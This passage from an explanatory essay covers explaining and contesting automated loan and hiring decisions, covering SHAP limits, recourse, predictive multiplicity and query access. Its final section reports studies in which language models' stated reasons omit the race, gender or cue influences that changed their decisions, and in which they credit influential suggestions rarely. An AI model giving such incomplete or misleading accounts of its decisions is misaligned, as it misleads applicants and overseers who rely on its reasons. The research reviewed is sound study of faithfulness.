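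Two explanations can disagree without either being false, as in the loan example, so these results do not show how many explanations are misleading. The way people resolved the disagreements is more worrying, because someone who always picks the explanation that matches her intuition will tend to miss surprising faults like the one with the word "Posting". Finding such faults is one of the best reasons to use these methods.

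### What Shapley values cannot reveal

Applicants usually want to know what would have happened if something had been different, and people often answer with Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these values alone are not a reliable guide. A small table can show the idea behind the proof. Suppose two lenders score applicants from 0 to 1 on income alone, and a higher score is better.

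| Income | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €30,000 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| €35,000 (the baseline) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For both lenders, the Shapley value of the applicant's income is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. A raise of €2,000 would help her with lender A and hurt her with lender B. The Shapley value depends only on the first and last rows, so she cannot use it to tell the two lenders apart.

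The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the value it would have if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, have both properties, but LIME in general does not.

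Now take any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts", and any rule for guessing which is true from the Shapley value. Call the rule's guaranteed success rate on models of the first kind its specificity, and its guaranteed success rate on models of the second kind its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

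A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works because one can keep a model the same near the applicant and change it farther away until the attribution takes any chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near her can therefore have the same attribution, and any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

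The result holds under three conditions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does. The model must come from a family flexible enough to bend, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear formulas. Finally, the reader of the explanation must know nothing else that would narrow the possibilities. If lender B had built its model so that more income could never lower a score, the dip at €30,000 would be impossible. The applicant would then know that a raise could not hurt her, but she would know it from the model's design rather than from the Shapley value.

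Because a theorem about guarantees doesn't establish how well SHAP does on the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would raise the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the applicant's own data point sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably, and no method beat guessing on images.

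These experiments are a slightly unfair test of SHAP because they treated a high value as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. In the loan example, income has a negative value because the applicant earns less than the baseline, but more income can never hurt her, and a careful reader would take that into account. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every way of reading the values.

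Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten features. This guarantee applies only if the output never jumps suddenly, and in the loan example it jumps at €30,000. A lender could run the model that many times, but an applicant normally cannot run it at all.

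Huang and Grote propose letting decision-subjects test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The limit would make it harder for a competitor to reconstruct the model. The refused applicant would need only three tests: the higher income, the clean payment record, and both together. The results would repair the explanation in her case by adding information that none of the three methods supplied. The proposal would be less effective for a model with hundreds of features, because she would have to guess which ones to test. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* raises a separate doubt about whether standard explanations help people contest decisions, because they can at best expose errors near a person's case and not in the case itself.

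### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

The applicant now knows that she needed €30,000 and a clean record, but not how to get them. She can look for a better-paid job but cannot undo a missed payment, although it may eventually drop off her record. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as race.

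They also show that following a counterfactual to the letter can waste effort, because changing one feature often changes others. In their example, a lender approves a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, so she is $25,000 short. The counterfactual explanations would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues then work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

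1. Infer what is particular to her. Thirty per cent of her salary is $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than the pattern predicts.
2. Change what she would change, by setting her salary to $85,000.
3. Calculate what follows. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is enough. She needed a raise of $10,000, not $25,000. The effects can also work against a person. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who follow advice to move a rice paddy uphill, where the colder air cancels out the benefit.

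They propose searching for the set of actions that changes the decision with the least effort, taking into account the effects of each action on the applicant's other circumstances. If the causal assumptions are right, this never takes more effort than acting directly on the counterfactual. They tested it on 50 people whom a model had rated as poor risks in German credit data. Acting on the counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. A 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual, but only one year under the causal method if he also asked for $800 less.

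These savings in effort depend heavily on the assumptions, including how someone chooses to compare a year of waiting with a smaller loan. More importantly, the method requires a complete account of how the features influence one another, with no hidden common causes. For the German data, Karimi and colleagues assumed a diagram linking four features and estimated the rest with simple regressions. No bank knows how an individual customer's savings will respond to a raise, and the applicant in the example would still be refused if she spent the extra money.

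Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. One of their aims was to help people check their data for mistakes, where causes matter much less. For example, correcting an income that a clerk mistyped would not alter the applicant's payment record. The same counterfactual can therefore help her check her file even if it is a poor plan for the next two years.

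Good advice can also stop working when many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants act on recommendations, the data change, and a model refitted to the new data may set a different threshold. Suppose thousands of people took extra shifts for a few months to reach €30,000 and then gave them up. The lender would find that borrowers just above €30,000 default more often than before, and its next model might require €33,000. An applicant who had reached €30,000 as advised could then be refused again.

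### Choosing which true explanation to give

A lender has to choose which method to use, and then the neighbourhood for LIME, the baseline for SHAP or the distance measure for a counterfactual. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that even a single method can offer more than one explanation. A lender could therefore generate several true explanations of the same refusal and send the one that causes it the least trouble. An interpretable model would at least let an outsider see what the lender had left out of its explanation.

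In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations designed for recourse can lead to what they call explanation hacking, which undermines the ethical case for such explanations. They want explanations to aim at understanding instead. Suppose a bank could truthfully explain a refusal either by the applicant's retirement or by her debts. A bank that wants to sound helpful will mention the debts, because she can do something about them. But only the explanation that mentions her retirement would prompt her to ask why the bank turns away pensioners.

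The law school example shows how easily this can happen without bad intentions. For a Black student with an exam score of 28, the counterfactual for an average prediction was a score of 33.5 and being white. Students can't change their race, so a method restricted to changes people can make would drop race and look for a higher exam score that was sufficient by itself. The student would get a true explanation that didn't reveal that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues also note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

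Deliberate deception is also possible, since experiments that Krishna and colleagues cite have made discriminatory models look harmless under LIME and SHAP. The European court's demand for the principles "actually applied" rules out a false explanation, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that is true but selective.

Regulators could reduce the problem by making lenders fix their method, baseline and distance in advance and use them for every applicant. Lenders could then no longer choose an explanation after seeing the case, although they could still pick settings that suited them overall. It would also help to send each applicant two explanations, one for understanding the refusal and one for planning, and this would cost little once the software exists. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to work better for detecting discrimination than explaining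 individual decisions. A regulator with access to the law school model could run it on thousands of pairs of students who differed only in race, without needing any explanations.

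## Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods do not give a refused loan applicant sufficient grounds for a reversal, even if the explanation is faithful and she understands correctly how lending works. They describe three kinds of evidence that could.

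### What counts as a wrong decision

Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. The normatively correct decision is to approve an applicant if she would repay and refuse her if she would not. The bank cannot know this in advance, so it approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment meets a threshold. The epistemically correct decision applies that threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with her data. If 80% of them repay and the threshold is 70%, approving her is epistemically correct, even if she later loses her job and defaults. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate and the data on file, either of which may be wrong.

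Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to rank four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest. "Nearby" people are those whose data differ only slightly from the applicant's.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data put her on the other side of the bank's threshold | Wrong data, predictive multiplicity |
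| Somewhere contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for her or someone nearby | A counterfactual or an anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone nearby, perhaps without changing any decision | A LIME weight that clashes with a correct intuition |

If her data are accurate and the decision about her was epistemically wrong, then both of the "somewhere" errors must be present. But neither error implies that the decision about her was wrong, since nearly every model is wrong about someone.

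### An error somewhere nearby

In 2018, Selbst and Barocas set out the legal case for using explanations to contest decisions, which is that people can compare a model's behaviour with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three intuitions and assumed that each was right.

People expect similar applicants to get the same decision. Using a standard set of German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. It refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the tree would have approved a loan of 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval.

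A made-up model shows how this can happen. Suppose each person's true chance of repaying equals a score x between 0 and 1, and the bank lends when the model's estimate of that chance is at least 50%. For scores below 0.5, the model's estimate is 2x. An applicant with a score of 0.2 has a true chance of 20% and an estimate of 40%, so the bank rightly refuses her. Someone with a score of 0.26 gets an estimate of 52% and a loan, although only 26% of such people repay. The counterfactual that she would have got a loan with a score of 0.26 therefore reveals an error in approving people with that score, not in refusing her.

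LIME's weights can also conflict with another intuition, that a change for the better should never lower someone's chances. For the same German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more money appeared to help. If larger loans are in fact riskier and LIME's simple formula fits the tree's estimates well, some of the estimates nearby must be wrong. (The formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variance that the suspicious feature contributes to it.) Even then, every decision may be right. Suppose that for a score x above 0.5, the made-up model's estimate is 2 − 2x, so it falls as the score rises. Someone with a score of 0.55 gets an estimate of 90%, and someone with 0.6 gets 80%. The estimates are too high and in the wrong order, but both people are more likely than not to repay, so the model is right to approve their loans.

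An anchor is a rule that is enough to settle a model's decision for similar applicants, almost regardless of their other features. Freiesleben and colleagues took an anchor from a simpler decision tree, which refused everyone who had certain types of current account and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months, a group of 83 people in the training data. The researchers compared this anchor with a rule of thumb that people borrowing for that long should get the loan if their savings fall into certain categories. Ten people met the conditions of both rules. If the rule of thumb is right, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten, but the comparison does not show that it was wrong to refuse applicants without those savings.

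This argument doesn't work against an applicant who has the savings. If the rule of thumb really is sufficient for approval, the rule and her savings records prove that the bank was wrong to refuse her, which is much more than proving an error in some similar case. But she didn't need the anchor to prove it.

The loan of 1,382 is also an extreme case. The decision tree behind it classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%, and Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The same reasoning applies to better models, but their explanations should look this unreasonable less often.

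### Thirty models against seventy

A refused applicant might learn more from other models than from an explanation of the one that refused her. Developers make many choices that have nothing to do with her, such as which random numbers to start training with. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

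Suppose a bank builds 100 equally good models in this way, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. Only one answer is epistemically correct. If it is approval, the 70 are wrong, and if it is refusal, the 30 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore errs on her with probability 0.70 or 0.30. Nobody knows which, so Freiesleben and colleagues take the smaller figure as a guaranteed minimum:

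probability that a random model errs on her ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

The 30% bound means that if the bank repeatedly drew a new model for the same applicant, it would give her the wrong answer at least 30% of the time. It does not mean there is at least a 30% chance that her actual refusal was wrong, because the bank has already drawn one model, and that model refused her. If refusal is the right answer, all the errors counted in the 30% are approvals, so the probability that her refusal was wrong is zero, whereas it is 100% if approval is right. Any figure in between depends on how likely each answer is to be right, which cannot be derived from the bound.

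The bound is also the same for very different cases. It is 0.30 whether 30 or 70 of the 100 models approve her, although she surely has a stronger complaint if 70 do. It is zero if all of them refuse her, even if they all make the same mistake. She would do better to ask how many of the models approve her.

The vote depends on which models count as equally good. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the same minority share the "conflict ratio" and found that a few hundred models can be enough to estimate it. On data about criminal defendants, 500 decision trees disagreed on 48% of the people, while a complete set of more than two million disagreed on 52%. But in an experiment on employment data, they included any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy of 77.6%. A bank could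 fairly object that a model that makes about 45% more mistakes than the best one is not equally good.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used a limit of about one percentage point and found less disagreement, though on different data. They studied RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and built 78 alternative models for the task. All 78 produced the same result for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test, and most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

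Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the risk scores, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with single models of a similar type, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. A bank with the same policy would approve someone whom 99 of its 100 models refused. The justification would have to be that the institution should bear the risk when there is doubt, since no bound on errors could justify that approval. This is easier to accept when a person's liberty is at stake than when the decision is about a loan.

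All of this assumes that there is a true probability for the models to get wrong. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a method of prediction. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably using figures for women with a particular mutation. Other doctors could have placed her in a different group and reached a different number. Freiesleben and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining the correct decision relative to a fixed set of features, but a bank will seldom have seen enough applicants with exactly the same features to check the figure. An applicant who accepts Höltgen's view can still complain that her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice, but not that the model got the true probability wrong.

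Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that a bank need not accept wide disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives 2,000 applicants an average repayment chance of 80% and another gives them 60%. If 62% of the group repaid, the first model's estimates were too high on average, and the bank can improve it by lowering them by 18 points. Repeating this leads to models that agree about almost everyone. For the remaining few, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or giving applicants the benefit of the doubt. The method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. A lender would also find it harder to use than most other users would, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

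The argument from multiplicity is also weaker where people make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. These officers read essays and references and had no cut-off score, so the result is weak evidence about automatic refusals by software.

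Even a decision that depended on a random choice may not wrong anyone. Creel and Hellman, cited in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), argue that isolated arbitrary decisions are not inherently a moral problem unless another right makes them one. One bank's refusal may be isolated in this sense, but not if it is based on a score that every bank buys.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

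An applicant has a much stronger case for reversal if the refusal was based on wrong data. In the loan formula worked out by hand earlier, two defaults brought the applicant's risk score to 0.88. If she proves that the defaults belong to another woman, her score falls to −0.12, far below the threshold of 0.6, and the bank has no reason under its own formula to refuse her. She may need to run the model on the corrected data to find out whether a correction changes the result. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access.

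The proof assumes that the model is epistemically correct. This assumption is unrealistic, but a bank can hardly reject it while using the model to refuse people. It also makes the proof awkward to combine with the one from predictive multiplicity, which takes the data as correct and questions the model, so neither proof covers an applicant who doubts both.

A refusal that is right given the data the bank used can also turn out to be wrong once the bank knows more. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for information outside the model's features that would change the correct decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. They appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, known as the principle of total evidence, which they trace to the philosopher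 Rudolf Carnap. They also offer a theorem that if the probabilities are the best possible ones, using extra information never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

The theorem is guaranteed to hold only at a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 70% has 100 applicants, each with an 80% chance of repaying. It approves them all, and 20 default. If the bank had learned from new evidence that 50 of them were certain to repay and the other 50 each had a 60% chance, it would have refused the second group. Of those 50, 30 would have repaid, so the bank would have made 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. It might still have been better off, because a threshold of 70% implies that a default costs it more than twice as much as losing a good customer. Weighting errors by their cost to the bank would make the theorem hold at other thresholds, but it would then show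 only that extra evidence is good for the lender.

Appeals also differ from the theorem in that applicants choose what to send. They will submit a letter from a new employer but leave out a new debt. The bank also has no model for how much such a letter should change a score. The applicant therefore has to persuade a person, which Freiesleben and colleagues expect to involve negotiation.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

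Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of proof. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the decision-maker should review the case, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They require only the triggering standard for contestability, which removes much of the apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues. The approval at 1,382 does not prove that the refusal at 1,344 was wrong, but any loan officer who saw it should want to review the refusal. A vote of 70 models to 30 is also a better reason to hold a review than to decide its outcome, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for such cases.

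Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant called Kenji learns that he would have got the job had he been white, that alone gives him a strong case. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such complaints out of their argument against counterfactuals, because their ranking measures correctness by the decision-maker's own principles. If an employer's biased records made race a good predictor of success, rejecting Kenji could be epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to research on fairness. Their choice has a practical reason, since most disputes never reach a court and a bank is more likely to give way to an argument from its own rules.

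When a generally accurate model is wrong about one person, a counterfactual helps only someone who knows how to interpret it. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model rates Yaojun as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. He could use the counterfactual to challenge the rating only if he knew how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

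Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Aisha, whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly, would spot the mistake if the explanation included her debt-to-income ratio, but it might not. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply ask her to check the data on file.

A method designed for recourse might tell Kenji only that one more year of experience would have got him the job. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it does not describe the smallest change, because the employer should not have used race at all.

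Checking one suspect feature at a time can miss a refusal that depends on several together. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. With three suspect features, such as race, gender and age, there are seven combinations to check: three single changes, three pairs, and all three together. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten features give 1,023, and more if a feature such as age has several values worth trying.

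### Letting applicants test the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. The bank would then not have to guess which counterfactual an applicant needs, and it would have less room to pick the explanation that suits it. The limit would protect both private information and the model, but applicants would have to decide, ideally with a caseworker's help, whether to test their most likely suspicions first or spread their queries over different kinds of features.

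Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, works out a similar scheme with a limit of 50 queries, which is enough to test every combination of five suspect features (31) but not of six (63). In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Because the change crosses the threshold, she may appeal and the employer must justify the difference, but the decision is not automatically reversed. The employer might reply that no real applicant has both a 2011 degree and three decades of graduate-level work experience.

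To test whether evidence matters more than explanation, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes with an outcome, people with evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. For people with evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Stewart acknowledges that the figures cannot show that access to evidence wins cases, since lawyers turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove. Stewart also did all the classification alone and, when in doubt, counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which made strong cases more likely to end up in the group with access.

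To provide query access, a decision-maker would have to keep the version of the model that made each decision, run a testing service and accept some risk to its trade secrets. People who learn how a model works can tailor their applications to it, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already privileged find this easier. Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave better in tests than in real use, as carmakers have done with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and penalties.

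Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. They reply to the objection about cost that if an organisation cannot support challenges properly, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. That reply is persuasive for a mortgage but harder to accept for a €10-a-month phone contract, where handling one contested refusal could cost the company more than the contract is worth.

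## Language models that give reasons for their decisions

When a scoring model rejects an applicant, explaining the decision requires a separate method. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can read a whole résumé, answer yes or no, and write a fluent paragraph of reasons for either answer. Recruitment platforms increasingly use such models to screen candidates. An employer might be tempted to send the model's paragraph to the applicant as the explanation, because it costs almost nothing to produce and reads like the work of a careful recruiter.

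How far anyone should trust a language model's stated reason for a decision depends partly on how the reason was produced. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer builds on that text, so the text can influence it. Such reasoning is faithful if it contains the considerations that moved the answer. An employer can instead ask for a reason after the model has answered. The model then writes a text to fit the existing decision, and the text is faithful only if the factors it names made the difference. In other cases, an ordinary scoring model makes the decision, and the language model only turns that model's SHAP values, which divide the score among the features, into sentences. This explanation is faithful only if the sentences match the SHAP values and the values accurately describe the scoring model.

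An applicant who reads any of these texts can judge only whether it is plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, because an explanation can be coherent and persuasive without describing what produced the output.

### The same résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared language models' hiring decisions with the accompanying reasoning. They changed only the names and pronouns on 111 information technology résumés to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four smaller models that anyone can download. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

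When the prompt contained little more than the task, the models treated the versions almost alike. When Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

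Asking for reasons seemed to help at first. With a description of Meta in the prompt, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they wrote a short justification first. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

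Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer built-in reasoning in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not acknowledge a demographic factor for any of them.

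In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, which described some twenty years of government and military IT work. In the model's explanations, the government background is a minor concern in Williams's case, because the core skills are transferable, but one of the main grounds for rejecting Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

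Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on two runs, but chance would not have produced changes that favoured the same groups so consistently. Karvonen and Marks also examined the internal activity of the four downloadable models. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they identified patterns of activity that distinguished the groups, then moved these to a neutral midpoint while the models processed the résumés. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. These results are good evidence that those models were using race, but only indirect evidence about Claude.

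### Hiring experiments in 2026

Karvonen and Marks knew which influences to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests attributes that might matter. It then rewrites applications to make each attribute more or less prominent, and the model under test decides on both versions. An attribute counts as an unmentioned influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

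They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race in their reasoning. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias few auditors would have thought to check for.

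Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the seven models, wrote about demographics much more openly than the others. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan cases it tended to describe such attributes as irrelevant, and the method counts those dismissals as mentions. If an applicant's ethnicity did affect the decision, falsely calling it irrelevant is worse than not mentioning it.

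It is less clear whom newer models favour, if anyone. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. That is encouraging, but the prompt was fairly bare, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps only when they made the prompt more realistic. The models also had to answer in one word, so the study did not test whether they would have given faithful reasons.

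Disability matters more for someone like Kyle Behm. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models across 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after that training and found that it had amplified all three effects. The penalty for disability was much smaller than among human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in earlier experiments.

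Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a result in the opposite direction in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions, and the average estimate for men was 0.98% to 2.82% higher. The versions also differed in adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which explained part of the gap. The models' written rationales described women as warmer and less assertive, mostly echoing those adjectives. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the pay gap. That effect rarely changed the wording of the rationales significantly, so an employer who checked only the rationales would have missed it.

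### The cue test

All these hiring experiments change an input and see whether the decision changes. Researchers test faithfulness more generally in the same way. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably influenced it, so they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. They leave out cases in which the model doesn't switch.

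According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention these cues in their reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used six kinds of cue to test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When a cue changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models generally mentioned cues more often than even the best non-reasoning models.

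Young repeated the test on twelve downloadable reasoning models with 498 questions. Across the models, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. By type of cue, it ranged from 35.5%, when the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, to 79.4%, when the cue was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young's cues were more explicit, and the studies may also have differed in the model tested and in what counted as an acknowledgement. Within Young's study, two ways of judging the texts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cues were used and how acknowledgements were judged.

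Where a model mentions a cue matters at least as much. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer would not know what the reasoning contained.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study the final answer in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave eleven leading models a user's suggestion along with each question, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. When a model had agreed with the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four runs, and as not influential if it did so at least three times.

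Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging how often it credits suggestions that made a difference and how often it leaves the others uncredited. GPT-5.5 scores (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%, and no other model scored higher. A model that always credited the suggestion would score 50%, as would one that never did.

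### What a missing mention proves

If a cue changes a model's answer and the model's stated reasoning omits it, the reasoning is at least incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers too often treat this omission as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of what happened in a large model, and what it does include may still have contributed to the answer.

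They tested this on reasoning that had failed the cue test. In many settings, replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had mattered there. When they let the models try again with a professor's opinion as the cue, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts. When the cue was an answer hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts hardly raised that chance, so only some omissions look like abbreviation.

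Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a cue's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. Todd Baker's name, for example, may have led the model to describe his government career more harshly, and that description may have led to the rejection. The reasoning would then have been a real cause of the decision, but Baker still could not have learned from it why the same career counted so much less against Williams.

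That makes the defence of incomplete reasoning weaker for decisions about people than for research on how models work. An applicant receives one letter from an employer, not sixteen, and the omitted factor may be the one he most needs to know. However, a low rate of acknowledgement does not prove that a model is deliberately hiding anything. Young suggests that models recognise the cues and suppress them in their answers, but a simpler possibility is that training has led them to keep final answers short and to the point.

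High acknowledgment rates need the same caution. A model that always acknowledges something as conspicuous as a claim about a stolen answer key may never mention a first name on a résumé, which is easy to overlook.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* moves the cue into the reasoning itself.

In a 2026 paper, researchers inserted a sentence such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's reasoning and found that it influenced the response. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted idea in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. The explanation a user gets may therefore omit even a consideration written out in the model's reasoning.

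### Reasons that someone can check

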